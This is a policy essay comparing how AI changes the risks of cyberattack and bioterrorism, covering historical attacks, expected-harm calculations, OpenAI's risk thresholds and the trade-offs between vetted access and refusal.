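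Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on more than the number of flaws. Bahrami and colleagues think attackers are ahead for now. Like Krishnan, they stress that an attacker needs only one way in. Attackers can also use AI without the legal and purchasing approvals that many infrastructure companies need. Governments and industry have few agreed rules for defending against AI.

Their point about slow adoption is the strongest because it fits what happened with Glasswing and the water systems. The claim that an attacker needs only one way in is less convincing. CSIS points out that Mythos's most powerful exploits chained several flaws together, so a defender can stop such an attack by breaking any link. An intruder also has to stay unnoticed at every stage, and in Irregular's tests Astra was no better at that than its predecessor. CSIS therefore recommends building networks so that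 no single flaw gives an attacker the whole system, which would protect old equipment that nobody can update.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser for cyber under President Biden, called AI a more "valuable friend" to defenders than to attackers, in a Reuters report republished by The Straits Times. She now invests in technology companies, but she has also led the response to serious attacks. She may be right about companies like Google and JPMorgan, which have engineers to check what the models find. Small utilities, hospitals and councils face the same attackers with far fewer engineers. In the short run, AI probably makes the best-defended organisations safer and leaves the worst-defended ones in more danger. Nobody knows yet what will happen once everyone has the models.

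### Repairing the damage

The sceptics were referring to repairs made after an attack, such as restoring power, rather than to fixing flaws beforehand. The evidence on these repairs has barely changed. In July 2026, staff in Braham, Minnesota, had their water plant running again in 90 minutes. An AI model that can write exploits can't stop someone from turning a valve by hand, and it can't build a replacement generator.

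Bahrami and colleagues suggest comparing how fast an attacker causes damage with how fast the victim recovers. If the attacker is faster, short outages can add up to a long one. Suppose hackers disabled ten water plants a day and crews restored eight. After a month, 60 plants would be out of action, even though each was easy to repair. AI might make this possible by finding new ways in as quickly as defenders closed the old ones.

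The weakness of this scenario is that the victims would respond. Once a plant has disconnected its controllers and moved to manual operation, as Plymouth, Minnesota, did, there is little left for a second attack to switch off. This works only if the plant still has manual controls and enough people to operate them. The United States usually responds to a disaster by sending crews from unaffected regions, but Small Wars Journal warns that simultaneous attacks in many places could leave nobody to send.

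AI has therefore left this limit unchanged for an attack on a single plant. Its effect on attacks on dozens at once is unknown, because no attacker has yet kept up a destructive campaign faster than the victims could repair the damage. The nearest case that Bahrami and colleagues describe is the second attack on Iran's petrol stations, in December 2023, which disabled about 70 per cent of them again but came two years after the first.

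## How cyberattack differs from bioterrorism

OpenAI applies the same definition of severe harm, and the same High and Critical levels, to hacking and biological weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explained why he worried more about biology. He thought cyberattacks were much less likely to kill people and that defenders had at least some hope of keeping up with attackers. He held this view even though hackers had already used AI in large cyberattacks and nobody had used it in a large biological attack.

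He was writing before Mythos. Models that are better at hacking weaken his point about defence, because attackers now find flaws faster than many owners can fix them. These models weaken his point about deaths less, because it depends mostly on what computers control.

### Three biological attacks

In the autumn of 1984, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in the salad bars of ten restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon. This was a rehearsal for a plan to win a county election by making other voters too ill to vote. The bacteria made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital, but nobody died. Health officials blamed careless food handling, and the truth emerged only a year later, after the group's leaders fell out.

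Aum Shinrikyo, the cult whose 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo killed at least 13 people, also tried biological weapons. It had plenty of money and several trained scientists. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but it had used a harmless vaccine strain, and the neighbours complained only about the smell. Its attempts with botulinum toxin also failed.

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. Scientists who reviewed the case for the National Academy of Sciences found that the genetic evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from.

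These three biological campaigns killed five people in total, whereas researchers attribute the deaths of dozens of American hospital patients to ransomware. Armies have killed far more people with biological weapons. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China before and during the Second World War, and some estimates put the deaths in the hundreds of thousands. But Japan had a large military programme and controlled much of the territory.

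Aum's failure is good evidence that money and scientific training are not enough to carry out a biological attack. It also helps explain why AI developers worry, because a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes. Amodei fears that a model could guide an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

### Deaths, spread and repair

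The worst biological attack could kill far more people than the worst cyberattack. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, and a deliberately released pathogen could be more lethal. A cyberattack can only kill by making something else fail, such as a hospital or a chemical plant.

An attack on a chemical plant is the strongest exception. In 1984 an accidental gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Hackers more skilled than the Triton group might be able to cause a similar leak by disabling a plant's safety system. Such an attack could meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm while killing a thousandth as many people as a bad pandemic. But most biological attacks could not start a pandemic. Anthrax, for example, doesn't pass from person to person, so the attacker has to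 expose every victim.

Contagious diseases and self-spreading malware both spread without further work by the attacker, but malware spreads much faster. In 2003 the Slammer worm reached about 90 per cent of the world's vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Only about 75,000 computers were vulnerable, however, because Slammer needed a particular flaw in Microsoft's database software. A new biological virus may be able to infect nearly everyone. Companies can also disconnect their computers for a few days, as many did during NotPetya, but people can't stay away from each other for long.

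Victims of a cyberattack can often restore what they lost if they kept backups, and a browser maker can send out a fix within days. Deaths from a bioterrorist attack can't be undone, and protecting the survivors takes longer. Regulators approved the first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily quick by past standards.

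The contrast is weaker when a cyberattack destroys physical equipment. Manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and a new one can take two years or more to arrive. If hackers destroyed dozens, utilities could run out of spares and have to ration electricity for months. Some biological harm is also easy to treat. Nearly all the salmonella victims in Oregon recovered, and antibiotics can save people exposed to anthrax if treatment starts early enough.

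### How often attacks happen, and who carries them out

The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, or more than 2,300 a day, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, treat that loss figure as a lower bound, since many victims don't report. They prefer a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year, which includes spending on cyber defence and has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the FBI's complaints are about scams that involve no hacking, but even a small fraction of the complaints would far outnumber biological attacks, of which there have been only a handful in decades.

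Cyberattack differs from bioterrorism largely because it can be profitable. A ransomware gang can extort one company after another, while a terrorist who releases a pathogen has nothing to offer victims in return for a ransom. Governments also routinely hack each other in peacetime, whereas most have signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

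Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears is that few people would want to carry out a biological attack. It might infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular people, and it could take months of patient work, which most disturbed individuals would not manage. He still considers this weak protection, because it would take only one attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible. Aum, for example, had the motive and the patience but failed because it lacked the skill.

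Thousands of people already have the skill to do serious damage through cyberattacks, and most of them want money or information. A model that taught more people to hack would add to their number, but its larger effect might be to make existing attackers more capable. By contrast, a model that gave more people the skill to make a biological weapon would remove the main obstacle that stopped Aum Shinrikyo.

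There are exceptions here as well. If the FBI was right about Ivins, a skilled biologist with access to a government laboratory was willing to kill. The Triton malware's makers were apparently prepared to risk deaths. A rule that covered only biological novices or only profit-seeking hackers would miss both cases.

### What the evidence can show

Because cyberattacks are common, researchers can check whether AI is making a difference. If a new model helped gangs attack more companies, more victims should show up in police reports, insurance claims and ransom payments. Researchers would find it hard to separate the model's effect from everything else that changed that year, as the rise in attacks by groups that use AI has shown. But if a forecast that AI would double ransomware were wrong, people could find out within a year or two and correct it.

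Biological forecasts get almost no such correction, because attacks are so rare that an extra one might mean AI had helped or might be chance. Developers therefore rely on experiments and expert judgement. OpenAI divides making a biological weapon into five stages: forming the initial idea, obtaining materials, producing more of the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. Anterola and colleagues point out that existing tests concentrate on knowledge, such as planning and solving laboratory problems. Researchers have no agreed way to test what AI adds to the last two stages, which have the greatest potential consequences and involve the kind of practical work that Aum had trouble with.

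A test of knowledge can also fail to show how large the danger is. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That increase is alarming if the likelihood without a model was one in ten and much less so if it was one in 100,000, and nobody knows which is closer.

Developers have trouble even deciding whether a model has passed a biological threshold. Anterola and colleagues recount that Anthropic conceded in the technical report on Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already gave "significant help" towards novel weapons if its threshold was read literally. Anthropic thought this reading missed the danger it had in mind, and in May 2026 it revised the threshold to match that danger better.

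Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate the expected harm from both bioterrorism and cyberattack, but found the biological evidence too thin to support an estimate. For cyberattack, they estimated that public access to a model that can carry out a whole network intrusion would cause an extra $67.9 billion of damage a year. This figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because they chose many of the inputs themselves and assumed that AI gives defenders no help. About 73 per cent of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where AI probably helps defenders most. Other researchers can replace these guesses with data as more incidents occur.

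This advantage mostly disappears for the disasters that the old warnings described. No amount of data about email fraud can establish how likely hackers are to black out 15 states. To estimate that, cyber experts depend on exercises, partial tests and judgement, as biologists do.

### Two ways to lose 500 lives a year

The expected loss from a danger is how often it happens multiplied by how much harm it does each time. Anterola and colleagues split the frequency into the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds, so that

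expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

An example with invented numbers shows why this can give a different answer from a threshold based on the worst single event. Suppose criminals successfully attack 100 hospitals a year, killing five patients each time. Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody releases a pathogen that kills 500,000 people.

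| Invented figures | Attacks on hospitals | Release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year | 100 | 0.001 |
| Deaths per attack | 5 | 500,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 500 | 500 |
| Expected deaths per year if attacks become twice as frequent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Thousands of deaths in one event? | No | Yes |

If AI doubled the frequency of either kind of attack, it would add 500 expected deaths a year, but a doubling of hospital attacks would be much easier to detect. Attacks on hospitals would rise from about eight a month to about 17, and within a few months everyone would know that something had changed. Hospitals could then improve their defences, and the developer could restrict its model. For the pathogen, the chance of getting through ten years without an attack would fall from 99 to 98 per cent. Nobody could detect that change from the record of attacks, so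 the first clear sign of the increased risk might be an attack that killed half a million people.

This is a good reason to act on weaker evidence in biology, even when the expected losses are the same. It may also make sense to give the pathogen some extra weight because, as with blackouts, losses are harder to bear when they come all at once.

A threshold of thousands of deaths in a single event goes much further than giving the pathogen extra weight, because it excludes the hospital attacks entirely. If criminals attacked 1,000 hospitals a year and killed five people each time, the 5,000 deaths would be ten times the pathogen's expected toll at its original frequency. Only the pathogen would count as a catastrophic risk, though, because no single hospital attack would reach the threshold. The hospital attacks would rank first under a limit on total expected deaths.

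However, such a limit would be hard to apply to biology. The expected toll would be 5,000 deaths a year if the chance of a release were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, and 50 if it were one in 10,000. A company could make its model look acceptable by choosing the lower figure, and no incident data would contradict it.

Real laws have the same problem with accumulated losses. Most of the cyber damage that Anterola and colleagues calculate comes from many small attacks, none of which would reach the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. They use $1 billion only as a rough yardstick for a year's losses and warn against reading their result as a breach of the law.

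### OpenAI's biological and cyber thresholds

OpenAI's High level for biology is mainly about how many people could attack. A model reaches it by giving "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. The High level for cyber concerns removing the bottlenecks to scaling attacks, so it is mainly about how much attackers could do.

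The difference in wording fits the difference between the two kinds of attacker, but the biological wording is more useful to a tester because it specifies who receives the help and what to compare it with. A tester could recruit people with basic training, give half of them the model, and compare the results on harmless laboratory tasks. The cyber threshold specifies no comparison group, so two testers could agree that a model automates attacks on well-protected companies but disagree about how much that helps a gang, or a military unit that already carries out such attacks.

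The biological threshold also has a weakness, because helping someone make a known threat may not lead to severe harm. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, although they used a known agent and, if the FBI was right, the sender was one of the country's leading experts on it. A novice's attack would have to be far more effective to kill thousands. The concern is still reasonable, because some known agents are contagious and OpenAI associates the High level with more likely and more frequent attacks. But it also takes judgement to get from the tested ability to a prediction of thousands of deaths. In 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

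To reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology, a model must either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. The Critical level for cyber also involves work without human help. But a hacking model needs little more than a computer and a network connection, while a biological one needs materials and working machines as well. It makes sense that the first model OpenAI declared Critical, Astra, reached that level for cyber.

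### Vetted access and refusal

A program's owner and a thief can both ask a model to "find the security flaw in this program." If the model always refuses, the owner loses a way to fix the flaw, while the thief may find another tool. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports OpenAI's view that no single safeguard is enough in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use overlapping techniques.

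Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* why knowledge of a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to most users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. By contrast, defenders may have no good use for research on how to make a dangerous virus. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, for example, after decades of work.

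Shevlane and Dafoe's argument also has an exception that matters for infrastructure. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys and replace the locks, which was expensive. Flaws in water pumps and power stations can likewise be harder to fix than flaws in web browsers, so publishing them is riskier.

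The usual compromise in cyber is to give vetted users access to advanced capabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this for a limited number of organisations. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published the same month, argued for vetting and admitting many more. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme has several tiers, and users who want a more powerful or less restricted model have to accept stricter vetting and monitoring. Many small hospitals and water utilities couldn't run such models themselves, so OpenAI planned to reach them through security firms. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasts this approach with Anthropic's tighter control.

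Broader access helps more defenders but gives attackers more accounts to steal or more chances to pose as defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate, as an illustration, that a developer would have to cut exposure to misuse to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The percentage depends on their guesses, and they found no proof that any existing programme achieves such a cut. The calculation suggests that checking someone's identity only once, at sign-up, is unlikely to be enough.

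In biology, developers mainly rely on refusal. Amodei says Anthropic trains Claude never to help make biological weapons and also uses a classifier, a separate program that looks for dangerous answers and blocks them in case someone tricks the model. In some models, classifiers account for nearly 5 per cent of the running cost. Such blocking does society less harm than a similar rule for hacking would, because very few people need instructions for a weapon, whereas every company with a computer needs to find its security flaws.

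The harm from approving one malicious user also differs. If one in every 1,000 approved users of a cyber model were a criminal, the result might be some expensive break-ins, after which the developer could close the account. A malicious user of a biological model might need to succeed only once. Monitoring works best when small attacks provide warning of large ones, which may not happen with a contagious disease.

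Defenders also take longer to turn knowledge into protection against a biological attack than against a cyberattack. Amodei hopes for better air purification, early detection and faster vaccines, but he expects prevention to help more, because a disease spreads by itself, while governments must organise vaccination and treatment for millions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

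Even so, refusing everyone would hold up people who are trying to stop epidemics. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, and in May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected institutions access for work on vaccines, diagnosis and early warning. The approved uses in OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) exclude experiments that would make pathogens more harmful. OpenAI also acknowledges in the plan that progress depends on laboratories, factories and public health services, so biological defenders need more than access to a model.

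The two sets of safeguards have therefore started to overlap. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse most forbidden hacking requests, and it vets some biologists. But if a company applied its biological rules to cyber, many defenders would be left without help. Opening its biological models as widely as its cyber programme would risk harm that the company might not be able to undo.

### One framework or separate ones

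There are good reasons to keep cyberattack and bioterrorism in one framework. AI could make attacks easier in both fields, most of the victims would be civilians, and other developers tend to reproduce a new ability within months. The same model may also be good at both biology and hacking. If a thief copied it, the company would lose control of both abilities at once, so one standard for protecting models from theft makes sense.

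A common framework also makes inconsistencies easier to see. Without one, a company might accept a one-in-100 chance of 10,000 deaths from hacking but refuse a one-in-1,000 chance of the same toll from a disease, even though the deaths would matter about as much to the victims' families in either case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies state the greatest risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a level of harm, and notes that the limit doesn't have to differ between kinds of risk.

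The argument for separate frameworks is that nearly everything below this general limit has to differ. Cyber thresholds can use data on losses, and companies could revise them every few months. Biological thresholds have to rely more on experiments, and waiting for incidents to confirm them would be reckless. Judging risk by the worst single event suits pandemics but misses most of the cyber damage now happening. Readers may also assume that two abilities marked "Critical" are equally deadly, although OpenAI mentions possible deaths in the millions only for biology.

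OpenAI could fix this without separate documents by keeping one limit on acceptable risk and one standard of security, and adding a measure of accumulated losses for cyber alone. It already treats nuclear weapons differently within the same framework, because outsiders can't properly study the danger without classified information. Agreeing on the common limit is harder, because the probability of a biological catastrophe is so uncertain that two careful experts' estimates could differ by a factor of 100.
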